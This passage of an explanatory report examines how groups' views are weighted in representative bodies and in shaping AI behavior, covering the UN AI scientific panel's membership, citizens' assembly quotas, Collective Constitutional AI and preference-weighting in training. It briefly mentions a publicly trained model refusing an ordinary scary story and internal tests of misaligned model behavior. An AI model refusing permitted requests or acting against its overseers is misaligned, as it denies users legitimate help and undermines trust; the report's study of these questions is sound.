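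Their model also assumes that countries form their opinions independently of one another. If several small countries always agree, they act like one large country, and the best weight for each may no longer be degressive. Recent votes in the EU's Council also raise doubt about whether large countries win more often. Müller (2026), in *Expanding EU majority voting is in the interest of small member states*, finds that size was not a key factor in who lost votes in 2025 and 2026. Hungary lost most often, followed by a group that included Spain and Germany. Müller warns against reading too much into this, since governments usually vote only once they have a majority for a compromise, and some vote against it for symbolic reasons. If the pattern did reflect how often people in each country get the outcome they want, the case for giving small countries extra weight would be much weaker.

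### Objections to the assumptions

Kurz and colleagues largely answer the objection that the formulas fit only yes-or-no votes, at least for decisions on a single scale. Dividing a budget among several regions is different because there may be no middle position. Few studies have worked out fair weights for such decisions.

All the formulas also start from a given list of groups. Under the square-root rule, a group of 64 million that split into four groups of 16 million would double its combined weight, from 8 units to 16. Under the Cambridge formula, every new country would add five base seats. Defenders can reply that countries rarely break up to gain seats, and that treaties settle which countries belong to the EU. This is much less convincing for groups that people can define or join more freely.

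The most serious objection to Penrose's rule is that people's opinions are not independent. Gelman and colleagues' election results had already counted against the assumption that people vote as if by independent coin tosses, and later theory shows how much the best weights depend on it. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* finds that different kinds of correlation lead to very different best weights. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, use methods that physicists developed for magnets to model voters who influence one another, and calculate the best weights in some of these cases. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) concludes that Penrose's rule "lacks robustness".

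*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) defends the square root rule as a choice for a constitution. Correlations differ between issues and change over time, so no permanent set of weights can reflect them correctly. The paper therefore calls it reasonable to assume there are none.

But not knowing how strong a correlation is differs from assuming that it is zero. Zero is a special case, because Koriyama and colleagues show that even slight agreement within groups makes proportional weights best when every win is worth the same. A designer who thinks some agreement is likely, but cannot say how much, should therefore choose weights much closer to proportion than to the square root.

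The independence assumption also weakens the case for having group seats at all. If nationality had no connection with opinion, a parliament could be elected without regard to nationality and still represent the same range of opinions. Groups usually ask for their own seats because their members share interests that others do not, and Penrose's rule leaves those interests out.

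## How do panels on AI divide their seats?

The United Nations (UN) set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. An early draft of the rules gave the world's regions equal seats on one of the Panel's committees, but the final version gives no region a fixed number. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for 40 members with "geographical and gender balance". No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer. Panels of ordinary citizens usually draw their members by lot instead, within quotas that match the population.

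### From equal seats to a limit per country

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and published a first draft in March 2025. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the two committees it proposed. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the Panel's work, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. The Assembly would distribute the advisory seats "equally among the regional groups", according to the draft text reprinted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025). The UN has five such groups, so each would have had eight advisers. The equal split applied only to the weaker committee, since the experts would have set the research areas and chosen the members of each working group.

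Governments also disagreed about how much control they should have. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted a plenary of government representatives, leaders elected by member states, and working groups of independent experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had negotiated for the developing countries.

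CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the May draft replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40, whose members an appointment committee would choose. The June draft gave that task to the Secretary-General. It also stopped requiring chairs and vice-chairs from all five regions and asked for two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Another draft later that month added a limit of two members per nationality, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

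Equal division between developed and developing countries therefore survived only in the co-chair posts. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. This arrangement gives the two groups equal standing, although most of the world's people live in developing countries.

### Members and population by region

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one nationality for each panel member. The table sorts the members into the regional groups that the UN uses for elections. It compares each region's seats with the number it would have under three rules the UN could have used: equal seats for every region, seats in proportion to member states, and seats in proportion to population.

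| Regional group | People (millions) | Members | Equal seats | In proportion to countries | In proportion to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 960 | 15 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 4,760 | 10 | 8 | 11.2 | 22.9 |
| Africa | 1,580 | 8 | 8 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 670 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 330 | 3 | 8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

"Others" includes Canada, Australia and Israel, and for elections also the United States and Türkiye, according to the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*. The Western group has more members than any of the three rules would give it, and more than three times its share by population. Asia-Pacific has fewer than half the members that proportional allocation would give it. Per person, the Western group has about seven times as many members as Asia-Pacific. Equal seats would have redistributed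 the Western group's seven surplus seats, but Asia-Pacific would still have had two fewer members than it has now. The gains would have gone to Eastern Europe and to Latin America and the Caribbean, the two regions with the fewest people.

China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. India, with almost 1.5 billion people, has one member, as does Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 47,000. Proportional allocation would give India and China about seven members each, but the limit of two members per nationality rules this out. The limit does not explain Asia-Pacific's shortfall, because the region's 54 countries could fill 23 seats with no more than two members each.

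The Western surplus comes from the many smaller Western countries with a member. Thirteen of the group's 29 countries have one, compared with nine of the 54 in Asia-Pacific. The United States adds little to the surplus, because it has about 4 per cent of the world's people and its two members are close to its proportional share of 1.7. The nationality limit may even have increased the number of smaller Western countries with a member, if a third American was passed over for, say, an Austrian. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* raised a different worry, that the limit could exclude world-class experts.

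The most likely reason for the surplus is that the resolution puts "outstanding expertise" first, and many of the best-known research posts are in rich countries. Eight of the 25 members from the other four regions, including four of the eight African members, hold posts at universities in North America or Western Europe. The member from Saint Kitts and Nevis, Alvitta Ottley, teaches in St. Louis, Missouri. The Panel would probably learn different things from someone who works in Senegal than from a Senegalese professor at Princeton, though the professor may also know a great deal about the country.

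Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* claims that more than two-thirds of the members come from the Global North or have a second nationality there. The official list does not confirm this. It shows 20 members from the Global North, or half the total, if the Western group, Eastern Europe, Japan and South Korea are all counted. At least seven of the others would need a second nationality there to bring the total above two-thirds.

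Gender balance is much easier to achieve, because the two groups are about equal in size. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men.

### Experts without a group to vote for

These numbers would matter more if members voted on behalf of their regions. The resolution says that they serve "in their personal capacity", and the United Nations' *FAQ* says the Panel represents no country or group of countries. The Panel mainly writes an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and it cannot set rules or prescribe policy. The 15 Western members are therefore not a bloc with 37.5 per cent of the votes, and Asia-Pacific governments do not lose decisions because of their region's shortfall.

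A region can still lose out when few of its people help to assess the evidence. Members decide which studies deserve attention and which risks come first, and an expert who has built AI tools for African languages may notice a gap that others miss. This is a reason to include members from many regions and with many kinds of experience, because the first member with a certain kind of knowledge usually adds more than the fifth. It gives little support to exactly proportional representation and does not require equal numbers.

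The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's regional information center. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. The Inquirer reported that she also objected to "the nontransparent way" its members were chosen and to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The UN had received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three of its agencies and offices reviewed them before the Secretary-General proposed 40 names.

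Governments voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. It could express these reservations only by withholding support from all 40 members. The package vote protected the overall balance by preventing governments from removing members one by one, but it left them no way to challenge a single conflict of interest.

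None of these objections was about the regions' shares of seats. Mexico praised the list's "solid balance", while China and Iran asked the Panel to attend to the needs of developing countries. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, Danish (2026) likewise expects the Panel to matter because of the global evidence it assembles, especially on development and digital divides.

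### Influences that a regional quota misses

Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. The UN's list gives their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. They are Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, so none of them counts toward the limit of two Americans. They do not breach the limit on affiliations either, because each works for a different company. The ICC had argued for including scientists from business because much of the expertise is there. That is true, but the four may share an interest that neither limit takes into account.

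A panel's mix of academic fields can also be unbalanced. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the Panel leans clearly toward computer science and engineering, with one member each from law, medicine, philosophy and psychology. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observe that the Panel's first report, from July, emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They say this emphasis resembles the research agendas of some prominent members. It could also reflect a sound judgment about which risks matter most, and they argue that readers cannot tell without an account of how the Panel ranked its topics.

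The Panel's rule for making decisions is also unclear. Before the members began work, Britain urged them to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it. Tucker and colleagues found that the July report presented a broad consensus and noted that "no member endorses every point", but did not explain what counts as consensus. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ten dissenting members could change a conclusion or only add a reservation. The UN says that the Panel's findings do not need its approval, so governments have less control over them than over the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which they approve line by line.

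Money is another possible influence. The July report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, conditions or declarations of individual members' interests. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues stress that missing disclosures are not evidence of capture. They recommend a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside, which would address this problem more directly than any change in the regions' shares of seats.

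### Drawing a panel by lot

Sortition replaces the search for outstanding experts with a lottery. Organizers usually invite a large number of people at random, then choose the panel from those who volunteer (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025, *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*).

Even the first stage, sending invitations, can be difficult. Germany's municipalities keep their own population registers, and organizers have to ask each one for access. For the national assembly on nutrition, organizers aimed to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of an invitation. A town with 0.1 per cent of the population has a proportional share of 20 letters, but organizers can instead send it 200 letters with a probability of one in ten and otherwise none, which leaves each resident's chance the same. A minority concentrated in that town, however,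 would receive many invitations or hardly any.

Gölz and colleagues designed methods that meet all these conditions, including limits on how many letters a small place can receive. Some German municipalities have as few as nine inhabitants, and many are reluctant to let organizers contact more than about a tenth of their residents.

At the second stage, organizers correct for some groups volunteering more than others. They divide the volunteers into categories, or strata, and set a quota for each. Suppose a 40-seat panel is to include eight people without a school diploma, because such people are 20 per cent of the population. Of 500 volunteers, only 50 have no diploma. Organizers draw eight from those 50 and 32 from the other 450. A volunteer without a diploma then has a 16 per cent chance of a seat, compared with 7 per cent for one with a diploma.

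The quota corrects the number of members without a diploma, but it cannot make those eight typical of everyone without one, since volunteers may be more interested in politics or have more free time. It also gives volunteers with a diploma a reason to conceal it, since doing so more than doubles their chance of a seat. South Tyrol's job quotas can reward false answers too.

Quotas on separate traits do not guarantee that every combination of them is represented. A panel can meet its quotas for women and for rural residents without including a rural woman. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible. Kalaycı and Micha (2026) point out in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* that six traits with three values each produce more than 700 groups (3⁶ = 729), far more than the number of seats on a panel.

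### A group too small for one seat

Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of a large population, and organizers draw a panel of 40 at random without quotas. Its expected number of seats is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. Each seat has a 99 per cent chance of going to someone outside the group, so:

chance that the group has no member = 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67 per cent

A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has exactly one member on a random panel of 40 about 27 per cent of the time, and two or more about 6 per cent of the time. A panel would need about 300 seats to give the group a 95 per cent chance of at least one member. Belgium's German-speakers are about 0.7 per cent of the country, so a random panel of 60 Belgians would leave them out about two times in three.

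Proportional quotas help large groups much more than small ones. A group with 30 per cent of the population should have 12 of the 40 seats. A simple draw can easily give it nine or 15, but a quota fixes the number at 12. For the 1 per cent group, the quota is 0.4 seats, which has to be rounded to zero or one. If everyone is to have the same chance of selection, the group must average 0.4 seats, so it can have a seat in at most 40 per cent of draws. It is then absent 60 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent under a simple draw.

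Organizers can guarantee the group a member only by giving its people a higher chance of selection than everyone else. One reserved seat out of 40 is 2.5 per cent of the panel, or two and a half times the group's share of the population. This overrepresentation is modest compared with that in Burundi's cabinet, and the other 99 per cent of the population lose less than one seat on average. But there may be dozens of groups of this size, and reserving a seat for each would soon fill the panel. The reserved member would also be alone, and the experiments on small groups suggest that lone members often struggle to be heard.

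### Taking turns across a series of panels

Some citizens' assemblies are permanent and draw a new panel for each period or subject. Belgium's German-speaking community has had one since 2019, with a standing council and rotating panels. Kalaycı and Micha use a series of such panels to represent groups that are too small for a seat on every panel.

In their example, four groups make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the population, and each panel has four seats. Two seats go to the first group and one to the second, and the last alternates between the third and fourth groups. Over two panels, the groups get four, two, one and one of the eight seats, which is exactly proportional.

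In general, a group qualifies for a member once its share of the population is at least one divided by the number of seats filled so far. For panels of 40, the results are:

| Panels so far | Seats so far | Smallest group that qualifies for a member | Chance that simple draws have left out a 1 per cent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.5% | 67% |
| 2 | 80 | 1.25% | 45% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.83% | 30% |
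| 5 | 200 | 0.5% | 13% |

A group with 1 per cent of the population therefore qualifies for a seat by the third panel, whereas simple draws would leave it out of all three panels 30 per cent of the time. Larger groups are represented on every panel. Everyone keeps the same overall chance of selection, so taking turns avoids the extra weight that a permanently reserved seat would give the small group.

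Organizers choose a measure of how alike two people are, perhaps based on age, region and education, and the method counts any set of sufficiently similar people as a group, so it does not need a list of groups. The guarantee is approximate, because the person on the panel may resemble the group's members without being one of them. The choice of measure also matters a great deal, because two people who speak different languages can count as nearly identical if the measure leaves out language.

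The strength of the guarantee depends on what organizers require. Kalaycı and Micha prove that representatives can stay reasonably close to their groups, however long the series of panels, if the running total of members must be representative after every panel, or if each panel and the final total must be. If each panel and every running total must be representative, the proven limit on the distance between representatives and their groups grows about fourfold with each added panel. That limit is of little use for a long series, though actual panels may do much better than this worst case.

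Rotation has a more practical weakness, because successive panels may discuss different subjects. If the first discusses facial recognition and the third discusses farming, a small ethnic group with a seat only on the third misses the subject that matters most to it. Rotation works best when the panels revisit the same subject or when the group has similar stakes in every subject.

The UN could also rotate seats on its expert panel among member states. Five successive panels of 40 would have 200 seats, enough to include someone from each of the 193 member states once over 15 years. The current resolution does not require this, and strict rotation would sometimes conflict with choosing the strongest experts.

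### Citizens' forums on AI

Organizers of an international forum have to decide whether to give countries equal numbers of seats or divide the seats by population. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The poll used a separate sample for each country. If such samples are equal in size, a resident of Spain is about seven times as likely to take part as a resident of the United States. This does little harm when organizers report each country's results separately, but it matters when they combine them.

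The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed climate change, allocated seats by population instead. Its organizers drew 100 locations in a lottery weighted by population, then recruited one member near each. Under this rule, India and China can each expect about 18 members, while a country of 8 million people has roughly a one in ten chance of having any. Neither forum had binding power, so Meta kept control of its chatbots and no government had to accept the Assembly's declaration.

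*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes assemblies with more power. Today, websites ask each user to agree to the use of their data, and few people read the notices. Asking individuals is even harder when a company wants to reuse old data to train an AI model. A randomly selected assembly would instead hear from the different sides and decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether to consent and on what conditions. Its members would broadly match the wider population in traits such as gender, education and region.

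Such an assembly would need to decide whom it represents before setting quotas. A model's training data may come from people in almost every country, so an assembly of one country's residents would not match the people whose data the company uses. Counting everyone affected equally would give speakers of a small language very few seats, even if the model could imitate their stories or reveal private details about their community.

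A small group could not keep its data out of the model if seats were proportional to group size and the panel decided by majority vote. Kyi and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum report that treats the ability to opt out as part of good consent. Extending that right to communities would let a small group withhold its data without holding extra seats.

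## How much does each group's view count in setting model behavior?

A developer that asks the public how its model should behave has to turn thousands of answers into one set of rules or one trained model. Every way of doing this gives some weight to the views of each group that answered and none to people who weren't asked, whether or not anyone chose the weights deliberately. If the developer counts each answer once, a group's weight depends on how many of its members answered. If it averages the groups' results, large and small groups have the same weight.

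Suppose group A is 80 per cent of the population and group B is 20 per cent. A survey with the same proportions asks whether a chatbot should refuse to tell jokes about religion, and 90 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B agree. Pooled weighting, which counts every respondent once, puts support at 78 per cent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30). The average of the two groups is 60 per cent, and support in the least favorable group is 30 per cent. Group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. This is the chance that a random member of A and a random member of B both agree.

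Now suppose the survey also asks whether the chatbot should tell such jokes but give a warning first, and 70 per cent of A and 65 per cent of B agree.

| Method | Refuse the joke | Warn first | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled weighting | 78% | 69% | Refuse |
| Equal-group average | 60% | 67.5% | Warn |
| Lowest group | 30% | 65% | Warn |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.27 | 0.46 | Warn |

The same answers therefore produce different chatbot behavior depending on the method. Suppose the population is 100 people and one more of them comes to support refusal. Pooled support rises by one point, whichever group that person belongs to. The equal-group average rises by about 0.6 points if the person belongs to A and by 2.5 if they belong to B, so a member of B counts four times as much. If the developer considers only the group with the lowest support, an additional supporter in A changes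 nothing.

Under group-aware consensus, a new supporter in B counts twelve times as much as one in A. A already has 72 supporters and B has six, so one more raises the score by 1/72 of its current value in A and by 1/6 in B. The score does not depend on the size of the groups. If B were only 1 per cent of the population, pooled support for refusal would be 89 per cent, but group-aware consensus would still be 0.27. This method is a form of parity that also gives extra weight to whichever group is more reluctant.

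### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried group-aware consensus on a real model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. They used Anthropic's existing training method, Constitutional AI. In this method, an AI system compares pairs of responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and training makes the better response more likely.

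The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company's tools did not cover it. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, since pilot studies without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. The filter made the data cleaner, but it gave no weight to the views of these people, who might still be affected by the technology.

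Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers supplied another 21 to start the process. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the model report crimes. That left 275 statements.

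Unlike residents of South Tyrol, nobody had to declare a group. Software placed people with similar voting records close together and then sorted them into clusters, which produced two opinion groups. The researchers scored each statement by group-aware consensus:

score = share of the first group that agrees × share of the second group that agrees

Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, so the groups agreed about most things. (With more groups there are more numbers below one to multiply, which tends to lower the scores.)

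The effective cut-off for entering the constitution was 0.723. If both groups supported a statement equally, each needed about 85 per cent agreement to reach that score. If one group was unanimous, the other still needed 72.3 per cent. Either group, however small, could therefore keep a statement out if a little more than a quarter of its members did not agree with it.

The researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They had not adjusted the training method and thought it was more likely to work with a document of similar length. This is a good reason in an experiment that compares two constitutions, but it does not show that 0.723 is the right level of agreement to require. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 60 ideas, a public statement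 would have needed stronger agreement to be included.

The figure also looks more precise than it is. Each participant voted on only some of the statements, so a typical statement received at most about 140 votes. If 50 of those came from one group and 85 per cent of them were in favor, the standard error for that group would be about five percentage points. A different sample could easily have put statements near the line on the other side of it.

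The researchers then merged similar statements so that an idea two people had proposed would not count twice. They did not weight the remaining principles, so a statement that scored 0.96 had no more influence on training than one that scored 0.73. A statement that scored 0.72 had no influence on training.

### What the public model did differently

The public constitution had 75 principles and shared about half of its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described good behavior instead of forbidding bad behavior. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds.

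The two models did equally well on general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was relatively large for disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which means they would choose it about 53 per cent of the time.

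Public input did not make the model's political opinions more like the public's. On questions from American opinion surveys, its answers resembled those of every political group slightly less than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Both groups had agreed that a model should be unbiased, and an unbiased model will not answer a survey as an American voter would.

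Some differences reflected less well on the public's choices. The public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles favored the "least scary" response, while the standard model told the story. But the public model also explained why the moon landings were real, whereas the standard model said it had no view. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often users would notice any. The study also did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

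In March 2024, Anthropic added a disability rights principle from this experiment to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The rest of the public constitution was used only for research.

### Statements that the cut-off excluded

Some statements, such as "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people in either group liked them. Almost any weighting rule would have excluded them.

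Other statements were left out of the final constitution because the groups disagreed about them. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as deliberately controversial examples. The constitution also contains nothing about supporting democracy or giving priority to marginalized communities, which were among the other opening examples.

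When both sides of a dispute are left out, the model still has to respond if a user asks about a conflict between liberty and welfare. Its response then depends on its original training data, the other principles, and choices that Anthropic made without asking either group. Leaving out both sides seems fair because neither group imposes its view on the other, but it preserves whatever the model would have done anyway, just as a tie between two equal blocs preserves the status quo.

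Pooled weighting would have settled more of these disputes, but in favor of the larger group. Whether that is better depends on how much the smaller group would lose. The votes don't measure this, because someone who mildly disliked a statement and someone who found it intolerable voted the same way.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their preferences with the Model Spec. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, but did not vote on principles.

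About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If every answer counts equally, Americans have roughly eight times the weight that a proportional world survey would give them. All participants had to read English. The sample was reasonable for a first test of the method, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about what people worldwide want.

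OpenAI used one of its own models to rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average could be 80 per cent even if the public were divided, for example if four-fifths of participants agreed with the rankings 90 per cent of the time and the remaining fifth only 40 per cent.

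OpenAI focused its proposed changes on preferences "shared across the crowd", but it had no formula like group-aware consensus to define how widely a preference must be shared. In one method, an AI model looked for disagreements between participants and the Model Spec, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, such as that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

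Staff then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, so participants had a say but did not make the final decision. The company's reason was that people who judge one response at a time cannot see all its effects. For example, a participant may reasonably want a chatbot to write a persuasive political message without considering what happens when a campaign orders a million of them.

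That is a good argument for some review after the survey, but it does not show that the company should do all of it. OpenAI has commercial and legal interests in the outcome, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it rejected a proposal because of a hidden danger or for its own convenience. The company also said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules in the Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

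### Public input in 2026

OpenAI published a more detailed account of the same participants' preferences in January 2026. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe how participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could write criteria of their own. When a response meets a criterion, it earns:

points = average rating × fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion

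Suppose 16 people give one criterion an average rating of 8, and one person writes a second criterion and also rates it 8. The first is worth 16 points (8 × 2, where 2 is the fourth root of 16) and the second is worth 8 (8 × 1). If the researchers had added up the ratings, the first would have been worth 128. The fourth root thus works like degressive proportionality, with criteria in place of countries.

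The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the model to explain the Islamic context, and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version included neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

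In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, participants preferred the response with the higher score a little more than 60 per cent of the time. Both versions matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about three-quarters of the pairs of responses. This gap is expected if people disagree, because a score can predict a crowd's average preference quite well and still be wrong about what many of its members prefer.

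The company's later documents describe public input in more general terms. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company has made many changes in response to feedback forms, public criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs". Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the document in October around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the models.

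Anthropic's current constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, is the company's "final authority" on how it wants Claude to be. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote it, rather than deriving it from a public vote. They list several Claude models as contributors and thank external reviewers for their feedback.

In May 2026 Anthropic described conversations with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says these discussions "might inform" Claude's constitution, and that the aim is not to align Claude with any one tradition. It gives no rule for weighing the groups against one another.

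Some decisions don't require a rule for weighing each group's view. One discussion, about how mentors help people act on their values, led Anthropic to give Claude a tool for reminding itself of its ethical commitments during a task. Misaligned behavior fell markedly in several internal tests. An experiment can show whether a suggestion like this works, however few people proposed it. But experiments can't settle questions such as whether Claude should joke about religion, and if people discuss those questions without voting, the company still decides.

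Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* also presents a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users, from 159 countries according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), described their hopes and fears about AI. The sample is about 80 times the size of the one in *Collective Constitutional AI*. It does not represent the world's population, and asking more users would not correct this, because it includes only people who already used Claude and accepted an invitation.

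### Weights inside training

A group's views can also gain or lose weight during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred responses higher. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the developer pools all the comparisons, each group's weight is its share of them, which may differ from its share of the population. In the example about religious jokes, if group B supplied only 5 per cent of the comparisons, apparent support for refusal would rise from 78 to 87 per cent.

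Pooling can also let the majority's preference decide nearly every response. If people prefer one response to another by 78 to 22, the reward model scores the majority's choice higher. A model trained to earn the highest possible score gives that response almost every time, not 78 per cent of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which reduces the effect. But the smaller group may still get its preferred response far less often than its share of the comparisons, much as a bloc with a fifth of the seats can lose every vote.

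MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to prevent this. It learns a separate reward model for each group of people with similar preferences and then trains the language model to maximize:

lowest value among the groups' average rewards

If the rates of agreement in the earlier table were rewards, this method would choose the warning, because the worst-off group gets 0.65 instead of 0.30. It would also replace the warning with any response that gave both groups 0.66, even though each of the 80 people in A would lose 0.04 and each of the 20 in B would gain only 0.01. The method gives all the weight to the worst-off group, so A's losses don't affect the choice unless they make A the worst-off group.

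Finding the worst-off group is also hard because people's comparisons show how much better one response is than another but do not provide a zero point. If A's rewards run from 0 to 1 and B's from −1 to 0, B may look worse off only because of how the software set the scale. A developer has to decide how to make the two scales comparable. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for curated training data for each community as a practical drawback of the method.

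Newer work allows weights between these extremes. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer that can afford human answers for only some comparisons and uses an AI model to guess the rest. The guesses are better for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide whose answers to collect. Each person has a score for how accurately the training data represents their preferences, with 1 for perfect accuracy. The value of asking a person one more question is approximately proportional to:

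expected improvement × priority weight × (person's current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The priority weight lets a developer favor a chosen group, such as the students for whom it designed a tutoring program. The number ρ sets how much extra weight goes to people whom the data represents badly. At ρ = 1 there is no extra weight, and the developer maximizes the average. As ρ becomes very negative, the best plan is the one that does the most for the worst-represented person. Ding and colleagues prove this for cases where only one such plan exists.

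In their main experiments they also tested ρ = −5. At that setting, the same improvement counts about 2.7 times as much for a person with a score of 0.6 as for a person with 0.8, because (1.3 ÷ 1.1)⁶ ≈ 2.7. It still counts more for the person with 0.6 if the person with 0.8 belongs to a priority group with double weight. A developer can therefore give one group a fixed preference while also helping whoever is worst served, and can calculate in advance which will prevail.

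With these settings, collecting the true answers for 20 per cent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the accuracy gap between models trained only on AI guesses and models trained only on true answers. The "people" in this experiment were written profiles with synthetic preferences, so the method still needs to be tested with real people.

These weights affect only the choice of questions, and every comparison counts equally during training. The trained model also uses each person's profile, so the aim is to predict what each person wants. The method has no rule for whose wishes should prevail when everyone must share one response.

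### Why equal weights predicted national opinion better

Wu and colleagues at Amazon compared equal and population weights directly. Their system estimates how a country's people would answer a survey question without seeing any survey answers. It divides the country into groups by age and gender, adding education, religion or ethnicity where these seem relevant. Language models then write several plausible points of view for each group and predict the answers that would follow from each. The system averages these predictions within each group and then combines the groups.

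The researchers tested the estimates on 2,088 questions and 131 countries. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual answers for four language models, where zero is a perfect match.

| Language model | Population weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 |
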